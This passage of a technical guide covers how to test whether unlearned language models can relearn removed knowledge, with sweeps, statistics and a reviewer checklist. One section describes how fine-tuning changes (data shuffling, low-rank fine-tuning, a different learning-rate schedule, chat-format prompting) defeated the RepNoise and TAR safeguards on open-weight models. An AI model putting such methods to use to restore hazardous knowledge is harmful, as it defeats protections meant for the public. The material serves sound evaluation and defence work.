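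Their standard relearning run is one pass through the fine-tuning data with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They ran it on the retain set, the forget set and both together. The table shows the average extraction strength over the three forget-set sizes for the 3-billion-weight models. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers.

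| Model | Before relearning | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

After fine-tuning on the retain set, the RMU model scores 0.123 against 0.071 for the reference, which a tester might well call a small leak. After fine-tuning on both sets, it scores 0.755 against 0.082 for the reference, so given about a quarter of a typical answer, it can produce the rest.

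The contrast was even larger when the forget set was 10% of the data. The RMU model scored 0.058 after the retain-only run, slightly below the reference's 0.064, and both models scored 0.075 after the forget-only run. Unlearning appeared complete in both tests. After the combined run, however, the RMU model scored 0.810 and the reference scored 0.075.

Part of this difference comes from the data, but part may come from the length of training. At the same batch size, one pass through 400 forgotten pairs gives a tenth as many updates as one pass through all 4,000. The retain-only run had nearly as many updates as the combined one and recovered little, so the forgotten pairs must matter. The experiment doesn't show whether the forget-only run would have caught up with ten times as many passes.

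### Five learning rates

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues vary the settings one at a time, using the 1-billion-weight model with 10% of the data forgotten. They also include their own unlearning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The extraction strengths below all come from one pass through the combined data with AdamW.

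| Learning rate | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest rate, RMU looks better than the never-trained model. Doubling the rate raises RMU's score nearly tenfold. At the highest rate, all four models finish between 0.109 and 0.134, so a tester who tried only that rate would conclude that every method worked about equally well.

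The highest rate damaged the models. Chen and colleagues track general ability with a utility score that combines nine measures on material the models should keep, and the never-trained model's score fell from 0.593 to 0.446. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, where RMU recovered most, its score was still 0.582. Testers can therefore easily tell the two kinds of failure apart if they record general ability next to the forget score, because too low a rate moves neither score and too high a rate lowers general ability.

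Each relearning result comes from a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.047 to 0.461. The RMU and NPO models in the appendix are also different copies from those in the main results. The 1-billion-weight RMU model in the main results reached 0.291 after retain-only fine-tuning, whereas the corresponding appendix copy reached 0.039. A relearning result for one unlearned model may therefore not hold for another made with the same method.

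### Optimisers that recovered nothing

Chen and colleagues then kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁴ and tried five optimiser settings, three of which they say did not work as a test. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on one batch at a time, left every model about where it started, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients that speeds up steady movement). Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, badly damaged every model, and the reference's utility fell to 0.297.

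The other two optimisers were AdamW and Adagrad. Chen and colleagues suggest ignoring any setting at which no unlearned model's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, since it can't be used to tell which method is more robust. That rule excludes AdamW at this learning rate too, because the largest rise was 0.099. Only Adagrad gave a usable test. It restored the RMU model to 0.597, while the reference reached 0.083.

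The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the choice of optimiser matters more than the learning rate, because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in different optimisers. SGD moves each weight by the rate times the gradient. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, so it moves each weight by roughly the rate itself. If a typical gradient is 0.001, SGD at a rate of 10⁻⁴ moves a weight by 10⁻⁷ per step and Adam moves it by about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as far. Momentum with the usual coefficient of 0.9 makes SGD's steps up to ten times longer, but they are still far shorter than Adam's. SGD might have restored a lot of the unlearned knowledge at a much higher learning rate.

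A similar calculation may explain why Adagrad did well. Adagrad divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of squared gradients so far, so its step shrinks as 1/√t if the gradients stay about the same size. Over 125 steps, which is one pass through 4,000 pairs in batches of 32, the average step is about a sixth of the nominal rate, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is close to the rate at which AdamW recovered most from RMU, and the two scores are also close, at 0.597 and 0.611.

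A tester who wants to compare optimisers has to search for a good learning rate for each of them. If there is time for only one optimiser, AdamW is the natural choice, since it works over a reasonable range of learning rates and most people who fine-tune language models use it.

### Data mixtures and more passes

The appendix also compares fine-tuning sets, at the standard rate of 10⁻⁵ and one pass. The RMU model scored 0.039 after the retain set, 0.038 after the forget set, 0.037 after a paraphrased forget set and 0.087 after an equal mixture of forget and retain pairs. The reference scored between 0.059 and 0.067 on these four. Only the full combined set raised the RMU model's score substantially, to 0.461. The sets differ in size, so this comparison has the same problem with the number of updates as the main results.

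The last variation is the number of passes through the combined data, again at 10⁻⁵:

| Passes | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After one pass, FRP is 0.052 above the reference and looks close to a real deletion. After ten passes it is 0.387 above. The ten-pass runs also make it possible to compute relearning ratios. With linear interpolation between the recorded points, the reference needs about 9.7 passes to reach a target of 0.35, FRP 5.4, NPO 4.3 and RMU 0.7, which gives ratios of about 0.55 for FRP, 0.44 for NPO and 0.08 for RMU. FRP is the most robust of the three by this measure, but its utility started at 0.405, about a third below the reference, and a model can relearn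 slowly just because it is damaged.

These ratios are reliable only if the learning rate is well chosen. In the one-pass runs, the reference learned most at 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate used here. At a better rate it would probably have reached 0.35 in fewer passes, which would raise all three ratios unless the unlearned models sped up as much.

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to avoid relearning runs altogether. Their predictor compares the weights before and after unlearning. Its score rises with changes to weights that matter for the forget set and falls with changes to weights that matter for the retain set. They reason that the gradient for a weight in a linear layer contains the activation of the input that the weight multiplies, so if retain data never activate that input, fine-tuning on retain data can't move the weight back. Computing the predictor takes 25 seconds for the 1-billion-weight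 model, against about half an hour for their shortest relearning run. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance between old and new weights. But they measured that rise only with the one standard setting, so their results don't show whether the predictor can forecast the result of a sweep.

### Durability claims that small changes overturned

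A published claim of robustness can fail for the same reasons. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested two defences meant to survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) first unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method robust under the paper's own red-teaming, which included 28 kinds of attack, mostly fine-tuning with different settings, and runs of up to 5,000 steps.

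Qi and colleagues tested the released models using only the kinds of attack that each defence claimed to resist. Several modest changes overturned the results.

- *The order of the data.* The original RepNoise test never shuffled the fine-tuning examples, so it gave the same answer every time. With shuffling and five seeds, the most successful run at two learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, three fine-tuning set-ups that had originally failed or only partly worked each restored more than 60% accuracy on the forgotten subject in at least one of five runs, where guessing gives 25%.
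- *The training program.* Replacing each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used library, at the same nominal settings, made the attacks more reliable. The programs differed in details such as which tokens counted towards the loss.
- *The learning-rate schedule.* A schedule that raised the rate more gradually at the start and lowered it towards the end succeeded consistently against TAR, while the original schedule gave erratic results.
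- *Which weights to train.* Low-rank fine-tuning largely broke TAR at settings where full fine-tuning had only partly worked. The paper that introduced TAR had already reported this, but did not stress it in its claims.
- *The wording of the test.* An early TAR model scored at chance on bare multiple-choice questions. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% with no fine-tuning at all. A later version of the model didn't have this weakness.

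Qi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the schedule result. They found that the TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps and that the loss jumped at the same time. They suspect that the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. If so, the defence worked partly by making an ordinary learning rate too large, and the runs that seemed to show durability had failed in the same way as Chen and colleagues' runs at 10⁻⁴.

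Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) needs a word of explanation, because testers often treat it as a cheap approximation to the full version. It leaves the original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The TAR result shows that even such a restricted change can restore more than full fine-tuning does, so a sweep that includes only full fine-tuning leaves out a method that customers and adversaries routinely use.

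Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they do not claim that durable safeguards are impossible in general. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks they tested and limit their claims to those attacks.

### Searching three rates without a reference

Reporting the strongest recovery over several settings is already better than testing only one. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this for two 3-billion-weight models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, that had been made to forget facts about celebrities. In one test, they fine-tuned each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest, at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶. In the other, they fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. They recorded the highest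 accuracy on the forgotten facts at any point in the search, repeated everything three times and averaged the results.

They chose those ranges by trying various rates on models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, and keeping the rates that restored the most knowledge. They then applied the same ranges to every method, including their own, SSIUU, which discourages a model from developing new neurons that merely suppress an answer. This could favour SSIUU, since the rates that restore the most in one kind of unlearned model may not do so in another. With three rates, it's also hard to know whether a rate outside the range would have restored more.

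The larger problem is that the results don't include a model never trained on the forgotten facts. On Llama-3.2, fine-tuning on the harmless data raised accuracy on those facts from zero to between 13% and 33%, depending on the unlearning method. These gains may not reflect any recovered knowledge. The questions have three options, and the researchers had excluded those that the unlearned model got right by luck. A model that knew nothing would start at zero on the remaining questions and drift up towards a third as fine-tuning changed its guesses. The score of 68% after fine-tuning a gradient-ascent model on a tenth of the forgotten facts is much harder to explain by guessing.

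### Running the sweep

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* comes closest to a procedure worth copying. For every relearning run on its Korean and arithmetic tasks, the researchers tried ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Each run lasted 500 steps, and they scored the model every 5 steps. They gave the never-trained model the same ten runs. Their plots show all the curves, with a thicker line through the best score at each step.

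That thicker line is the best-of-sweep curve. If a_s(t) is the score after t steps with setting s, and S is the set of all the settings in the sweep, then

best-of-sweep score at t = the highest a_s(t) over all s in S

At each step, the curve takes the best value across all settings, which is the highest for a score and the lowest for a loss. It first reaches a target score at the same step as the fastest setting, so the measures from the earlier sections still apply. No single run has to follow the curve, since a high learning rate may lead for the first 50 steps and a lower one after that. An adversary who has to commit to one rate would do slightly worse than the curve, but a safety test should err towards overestimating the adversary.

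The full procedure adds a few things to this.

1. Fix the grid before seeing any results. Learning rates should go up by a factor of two or three, since equal additions would bunch them at one end. The range is wide enough when the lowest rate restores almost nothing, the highest one damages the model and the best lies in between. If the best rate is at either end, the tester should extend the range. A reasonable grid for a language model has ten rates for AdamW, each with full and low-rank fine-tuning, which makes 20 runs per model. A second optimiser needs its own ten rates.
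2. Confirm that the grid can find knowledge that is there. The easiest way is to include a model that has had only light unlearning and that the tester expects to relearn quickly. If no setting brings back its knowledge, the sweep can't clear any other model.
3. Run every setting on the unlearned and never-trained models, with the same data, number of steps and scoring points.
4. Apply a floor on general ability, and discard scores from any point at which a model falls below it.
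5. Use one set of questions to choose the best setting at each budget, and another to report the score.
6. State the budget, including the runs that failed.

Wrecked models usually score low on the forgotten knowledge too, so the best-of-sweep curve already excludes most of them. The utility floor removes runs that recite the forgotten answers but can do little else, which are no use to an adversary who wants a working model. In Chen and colleagues' learning-rate table, a floor of 90% of each model's utility before fine-tuning would remove only the runs at 10⁻⁴. A floor of 95% would also remove the reference's best run, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and lower its best score from 0.135 to 0.103. The tester should therefore fix the floor in advance. For a deletion test, it is better to report the curves with and without the floor, because a broken model that recites deleted facts still had them in its weights.

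### Why the best of many runs scores too high

Picking the highest of several scores picks the luckiest as well as the best. Suppose that ten settings all restore a model to a true accuracy of 50%, and that the test has 100 questions. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores of this kind is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the tester would report about 58% for a model whose accuracy is 50% at every setting. The average overestimate is about 6 points with 5 settings and about 9 with 20. Yang and colleagues also took the highest score over time, which increases the expected overestimate. In practice, all the runs use the same questions, so the scores are not independent and the overestimate will usually be smaller.

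Deeb and Roger's tests on real facts each have 157 questions with four options. If ten models guessed at random on a test of that size, the best score would average about 30%, close to the 31.2% that their never-trained model reached on the invented birthdays.

The two excesses partly cancel if both models go through the same sweep, but not if the tester tries 20 settings on the unlearned model and 3 on the never-trained one. In the example with 100 questions, two identical models would then appear to differ by about five points, and the unlearned one would seem to have residual knowledge.

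The remedy is to split the test questions into a selection set and a final set, keeping all questions about the same fact together. For each model and each budget, the tester finds the setting that scores highest on the selection questions, then reports that setting's score on the final questions. Luck on the selection questions doesn't carry over to the final ones. The reported score may fall slightly short of the true best, because the tester will sometimes choose the second-best setting. Splitting also leaves fewer questions for the final score, and with 50 instead of 100, σ rises from 5 to about 7 points. Splitting isn't worth the trouble when the test is very large. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* measures loss on 500,000 held-out tokens of Korean, so chance variation should be negligible.

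### Tuning the two models separately

Using the same learning rate for both models isn't necessarily fairer, because they start from different weights. Qi and colleagues' gradient plots show that unlearning can leave a model with weights for which the usual rate is much too large. The never-trained model has to learn the facts from scratch, so it may need a higher rate than a model that only has to uncover them.

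Chen and colleagues' table shows that the choice of learning rate can change the result. RMU did best at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the reference at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Comparison | RMU | Never-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.508 |
| Both at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 | 0.135 | 0.223 |
| Each at its best rate | 0.611 | 0.135 | 0.476 |

Using RMU's best learning rate for both models makes the gap a little too large, while using the reference's best rate for both makes it less than half its proper size. RMU fails either way, but a better unlearning method might pass one comparison and fail the other.

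Tuning separately means trying the same grid of settings on each model and choosing the best setting for each. It also means extending the grid for both models when one model's best learning rate is at the edge. Separate tuning also covers the choice between full and low-rank fine-tuning.

### Stating the budget

Qi and colleagues compare durability claims with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A relearning result also needs to state which tools were used and for how long. For example, someone else can check the claim that "the model did not reach the target within 500 steps of 8 examples each, using AdamW at any of ten learning rates, with full or low-rank fine-tuning". "The model did not reach the target" means little without those details.

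A good rule is to continue the runs until the never-trained model has reached the target or clearly stopped improving. Chen and colleagues' never-trained model had barely begun to learn after five passes and reached 0.365 after ten. With a target of 0.35, runs of five passes would have given no step count for that model, and so no exact ratio for any method.

The report should also distinguish the compute used by the winning run from that used by the whole sweep, because an adversary who reads the published settings can skip the search. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight model and 40 question-answer pairs, a run of 200 steps took about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A sweep of 20 such runs takes 8 × 10¹⁶, which a modern data-centre chip could do in a few minutes, so having to search hardly protects the model. Testing takes longer because of loading, scoring and repetition. Chen and colleagues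 report half an hour for their shortest run on a 1-billion-weight model. At that rate, testing 20 settings on each of two models would take 20 hours on one graphics card, before any repeats with new seeds.

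## Repeating the runs and stating the uncertainty

Those 20 hours cover one run at each setting. Repeating the test with a new random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) would give somewhat different step counts and so a different relearning ratio. In the invented example, Model B's ratio of 0.63 might reflect knowledge that survived unlearning, or the never-trained model might have had a slow run.

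### Five sources of chance

Chance enters a relearning test at five points, and researchers differ in which of them they repeat.

- *The original training run.* Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 copies of each image classifier. They note that researchers commonly start every unlearning run from a single trained model. Chen and colleagues used seed 42 at every stage.
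- *The unlearning run.* *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats this with four seeds on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The runs agreed closely for the first few unlearning steps and then drifted steadily apart, so long unlearning runs probably need more repeats than short ones.
- *The training of the never-trained model.* Glarou and Jaggi pretrained theirs once. *RULER* (2026) trains new ones for each of five randomly drawn forget sets. The differences can be large enough to detect. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a statistical test distinguished a retrained model from others that had trained on the same retained data with a different batch size or half as many steps.
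- *The sample and order of the fine-tuning data.* Qi and colleagues shuffled the data five ways, and some attacks on TAR succeeded in only some of the five runs. *BLADE* (2026) reports relearning from one seed, although it uses five for the scores that an AI judge gives to the models' answers. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) fine-tunes on the first half of ten forgotten authors, which is one of 252 possible halves.
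- *The finite test set.* Every run answers the same questions, so new seeds don't show how much the result depends on which questions the tester happened to write.

Error in the test score shifts a step count by roughly the size of the error divided by the slope of the curve. Near 55%, the never-trained model in the example gains 0.06 points per step. On a 100-question test, the score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, which moves the crossing by about 83 steps in either direction. With 1,000 questions, it would move by about 26 steps. The tester can estimate this error without more training by using a bootstrap, which means drawing a new set of questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats and keeping all questions about one fact together, then recalculating the ratio from the stored answers. The spread of the ratio over a thousand such draws shows how much it depends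 on the questions.

None of these repeats shows what would happen with a different forget set. *RULER* finds that one of its measures varied much more between forget sets of 12 examples or fewer (a standard deviation of 0.112) than between sets of at least 1,000 (0.015). A change of task can reverse the result. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators forget chosen classes of pictures. On handwritten digits, the unlearned generator relearned more slowly than one retrained without the forgotten class, but on celebrity faces it relearned faster.

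### One model or a method

Which stages to repeat depends on the claim. If a developer wants to release one particular unlearned model, variation in the original training and the unlearning doesn't matter, because both have already happened. The tester needs several fine-tuning runs on that model and several never-trained models to compare it with. If the claim is that an unlearning method works, the tester has to repeat the original training, the unlearning and the fine-tuning, because another trained model might have responded differently.

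Lanyon and colleagues show why repeating only the unlearning isn't enough for a claim about a method. Suppose a tester trains I original models, unlearns each one J times, and averages the result. Writing σ²(train) for the variance due to the original training and σ²(unlearn) for the variance due to unlearning:

variance of the average = (1/I) × [σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn)/J]

Increasing J, the number of unlearning runs per trained model, shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, which makes an image classifier forget a class by training it on noise, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged about 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten unlearning runs from one trained model would give a mean accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Ten trained models with one unlearning run each would reduce it to 2.5 points.

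The problem is worse for methods with no randomness of their own. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. The corrected version by Lanyon and colleagues gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, so ten repeats would show no variation. But across different trained models, its accuracy on the forgotten classes had a variance of about 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

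These are averages over several classes that differed widely. They describe accuracy straight after unlearning, so the sizes may not carry over to relearning speed. In some tests, the unlearning run mattered more than the original training. The problem also occurs in language models. When the same researchers trained five copies of a 1-billion-weight Llama model on the TOFU authors and made each forget 1% of the data, the results for gradient ascent covered nearly the whole possible range.

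They also derive the most efficient number of unlearning runs per trained model:

J = √[ (σ²(unlearn)/σ²(train)) × (cost of training ÷ cost of unlearning and testing) ], rounded up

Training that Llama model on TOFU took them about ten minutes. If unlearning and relearning together take half an hour and the variances are in the same ratio as UNSIR's, the formula gives 0.44 runs per original model, which rounds up to 1. The tester should therefore train a new original model for every run. If training took 100 times as long as the test, the best number would be 8 runs per original model.

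### Five runs of each model

Suppose the tester repeats the whole chain five times for methods A and B, and also trains five never-trained models, each with its own seed and order of fine-tuning data. The target is 55% and the budget is 400 steps.

| Model | Steps to 55%, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 240, 260, 283, 310, 325 | 283 |
| A | 60, 70, 75, 85, 110 | 75 |
| B | 130, 165, 179, 250, not reached by 400 | 179 |

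The median runs match the earlier single runs. The ratios of the medians are about 0.27 for A and 0.63 for B. The ratio for A was 0.26 before, and the difference is due to rounding.

With only one never-trained run, the tester might have got 240 steps or 325, which would give a ratio of 0.75 or 0.55 against B's median. Sharing a single never-trained model among all the methods saves compute, but if that model's step count is unusually high or low, every method's ratio will be too low or too high.

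### Medians and survival curves

Statisticians call a result such as "not reached by 400" censored. Model B's mean can't be calculated, because its fifth run had not reached the target by step 400. The mean would be 225 if that run would have needed 401 steps, and 945 if it would have needed 4,000. The median is 179 however many steps the run would have needed, because it is the slowest of the five. If three of the five runs had missed the target, the median would be "more than 400".

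A survival curve uses all the runs. In medicine, it shows the share of patients still alive at each time. Here it shows the share of runs that have not yet reached the target:

| Step | Never-trained | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 300 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Method B's curve falls below the curve for the never-trained models but ends above it. Most copies made with method B relearned faster than the never-trained models, but one relearned more slowly than any of them. The tester should check that copy's general ability before treating its slowness as evidence that the method works.

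If some runs stop early for other reasons, such as a crashed machine, the tester can use the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Whenever a run reaches the target, the estimate multiplies the surviving share by

1 − (runs reaching the target at that step ÷ runs still going just before it)

Suppose a sixth copy of B crashed at step 170 without reaching 55%. The estimated share of runs still below 55% is 5/6 after step 130 and 2/3 after step 165. At step 179, one of the three remaining runs reaches 55%, so the share falls to 4/9 and the median is still 179. The estimate is reliable only if the reason a run stopped has nothing to do with its progress. A tester who cancels runs because they look slow will bias the curve.

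Scoring at intervals causes a milder form of censoring. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) scores its models on the TOFU authors once per epoch, which is every 13 updates, so a count of 26 means only that the model crossed the target between updates 14 and 26. Shilov and colleagues average their losses over three runs but give no spread for their step counts.

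### Testing for a difference

A rank test suits these data because it uses only the order of the runs, so the censored run can rank last without an exact value. For A, all five runs were faster than all five never-trained runs. If the two kinds of model relearned at the same speed, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ranks between them would be equally likely. Only two of those separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

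For B, the unlearned copy was faster in 19 of the 25 possible pairings with a never-trained run. Of the 252 arrangements, 56 are at least as lopsided in either direction, so p is about 0.22. Five runs of each model are enough to show that A relearns faster than the never-trained model, but they don't settle the question for B. If B's true chance of being faster in a pairing is the observed 76%, a standard approximation suggests the tester would need about 20 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

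With three runs of each, a common number, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold however clear the result is. The six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative than a p-value, and the same pairings can provide one if the distributions of the two models' step counts differ only by a constant factor. The tester divides each of the five unlearned counts by each of the five never-trained counts, sorts the 25 ratios, and takes the third from each end as the limits of an interval with about 97% confidence. The interval for A runs from 0.21 to 0.39. The interval for B starts at 0.46 and has no upper limit, because the third-highest ratio involves the censored run.

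Repeating a full sweep over the settings five times usually takes too much compute. The tester can run the sweep once, then rerun only each model's best setting with new seeds and leave the sweep's scores out of the final result.

### Claiming a match

B's p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that B relearns at the same speed as the never-trained model. The data are also compatible with a ratio of 0.5, which would be a serious failure. A high p-value shouldn't count as success, because then the easiest way to pass would be to do fewer runs.

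The standard score on TOFU invites this mistake. *Forget quality* is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap D between the cumulative distributions of the unlearned and retain models' truth ratios. Maini and colleagues describe it as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same. With n answers from each model, their formula gives

p = 2 × exp(−D² × n)

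A gap of 0.2 gives p = 0.40 with two forgotten authors (n = 40), a comfortable pass, but p = 0.0007 with ten authors (n = 200), a clear failure. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the score measures how detectable a difference is and not how large it is. It also reports that every method it compares does worse when the forget set grows from two authors to ten.

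To claim a match, the tester has to set a margin, the largest difference that is small enough to ignore, and then show that the true difference falls within it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the ratio is above the lower limit of the margin and the other whether it is below the upper limit, and both must succeed. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio has to fit inside the margin.

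Suppose the tester has chosen a margin of 0.8 to 1.25, which drug regulators use for generic medicines. The fifth ratio from each end of the sorted list gives an interval with about 90% confidence. B's interval starts at 0.51, below the margin, so the runs don't show that B matches the never-trained model, just as they didn't show a difference. If a third method, C, gives counts of 255, 270, 290, 300 and 330, its interval runs from 0.89 to 1.17. This is inside the margin, so five runs are enough to support a claim that C matches the never-trained model on this measure. A developer who only wants to withhold an ability can drop the margin's upper limit.

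The tester needs to fix the margin before the runs, because otherwise they could widen it to fit the result. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, fixed theirs in advance when they tested whether it matters which weights the unlearning method SalUn updates. They compared SalUn's choice of weights with a random choice and with updating all the weights, and measured how often the forgotten class could still be recognised from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, and all the differences were reliably within a margin of 5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, the differences were at most 1.9 points, but the score varied so much between classes that the tests established neither a difference nor a match. They had ten forgotten classes and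 estimated that they would need about 40 to settle the question.

Habbati and colleagues based their margin partly on the variation between seeds, which was 3 to 4 points. A margin set this way gets wider as the test gets noisier. A safer approach is to base the margin on what would matter to the person relying on the result, and to use the noise to decide the number of runs.

A failed equivalence test can also be misread as evidence of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses TOST to check whether unlearning returns fine-tuned models to their state before fine-tuning, comparing the unlearned and original models on the retain set with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes equivalence as "rejected" when the tests fail. But in one failed test, the values were 1.0 for the original model and 0.979 for the unlearned one, a difference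 well inside the margin. Those data were too few or too noisy to show equivalence, and they don't show a meaningful difference either.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* proposes testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original, partly because retrained models differ from one another. This test is useful for catching failures, but it is a lenient standard for success, since a model can be closer to the retrained one and still have plenty of residual knowledge. It also starts by assuming that unlearning worked, so it will tend to pass the model when there is too little data.

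### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check a relearning result against these points:

1. The researchers fixed the target scores, the budget and any equivalence margin before they saw the curves.
2. They fine-tuned a never-trained model on the same data, with the same search over settings, and report its general ability beside the unlearned model's.
3. They say whether the fine-tuning data contain the answers and, if not, how they checked.
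4. They say whether the claim is about one model or a method, and which of the five sources of chance each repeat varied.
5. They list the step count of every run, including the runs that missed the target, and say how often they scored the models.
6. They use medians or survival curves if any run missed the target.
7. They give an interval for the relearning ratio, and the test has enough runs to detect a difference that would matter.
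8. They support any claim of a match with an interval that fits inside the margin, and not with a high p-value.

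## When relearning speed misleads

A test can meet every point on that checklist and still lead to a wrong conclusion, because relearning speed depends on more than the knowledge left in the weights. A model may relearn quickly with none of the knowledge left, or slowly with almost all of it intact. The test is still worth running because it can reveal knowledge that no check of outputs would.

### Copying a model that never learned

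In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a model that knew Korean or multiplication learned to give the same outputs as a model never trained on that subject. It still relearned the subject much faster than that model did.

The models were small enough to train from scratch, and those for the language task had 100 million weights. In the arithmetic task, the training data for both the original and the never-trained model included addition and subtraction, as equations and word problems, so the never-trained model lacked only multiplication and division.

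The researchers used distillation to make two copies of the never-trained model, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. They trained each copy to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities and the never-trained model's on the retain and forget sets. The divergence fell almost to zero for both copies.

In the 500-step relearning runs that followed, only the copy that started from the original's weights had a clear lead over the never-trained model. It led at every learning rate, and also when the researchers took the best rate at each step.

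The copying itself doesn't explain the advantage, because the random-weight copy also had extra training on the forget set and gained none. The amount of earlier training is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared between the two arithmetic models, which had trained for the same number of steps. In the language experiment, the original might have been a better learner because it had processed two billion tokens and the never-trained model only one billion. The advantage therefore most likely came from what the original's weights still held about the forgotten task.

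The copy that relearned fast matched the never-trained model only on text like that in the retain and forget sets, so a more thorough output test might have told them apart. Korean also made up half of the original model's training text, far more than the share of any topic a developer would want to remove from a commercial model.

Two further experiments support the link between relearning speed and residual knowledge. In one, the researchers replaced the never-trained teacher with models that had been through ordinary unlearning, and distilled each into a randomly initialised network. The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied. Distillation worked least well for an RMU model on the arithmetic task. The RMU model still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, against 1.3% for a model unlearned with another method, so its outputs may have passed some of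 the ability on to the copy.

In the other, they destroyed an unlearned model's weights by degrees:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

They then distilled the unlearned model into its own damaged copy until the copy had regained at least 95% of its performance on retained material, or had trained on the pretraining data once. They tried α values from 0.1 to 0.8. The more of the old weights they destroyed, the more slowly the repaired model relearned. On Korean the relation was roughly linear, but on arithmetic relearning slowed little until α reached about 0.55.

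### A trace that relearning doesn't measure

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for residual knowledge without any relearning. They collected texts that a language model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, and matched each with a control text written in the same style, which the model does not reproduce. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell recited texts from controls. To stop the probe from just recognising particular words, they trained it on all but one pair and tested it on the remaining pair.

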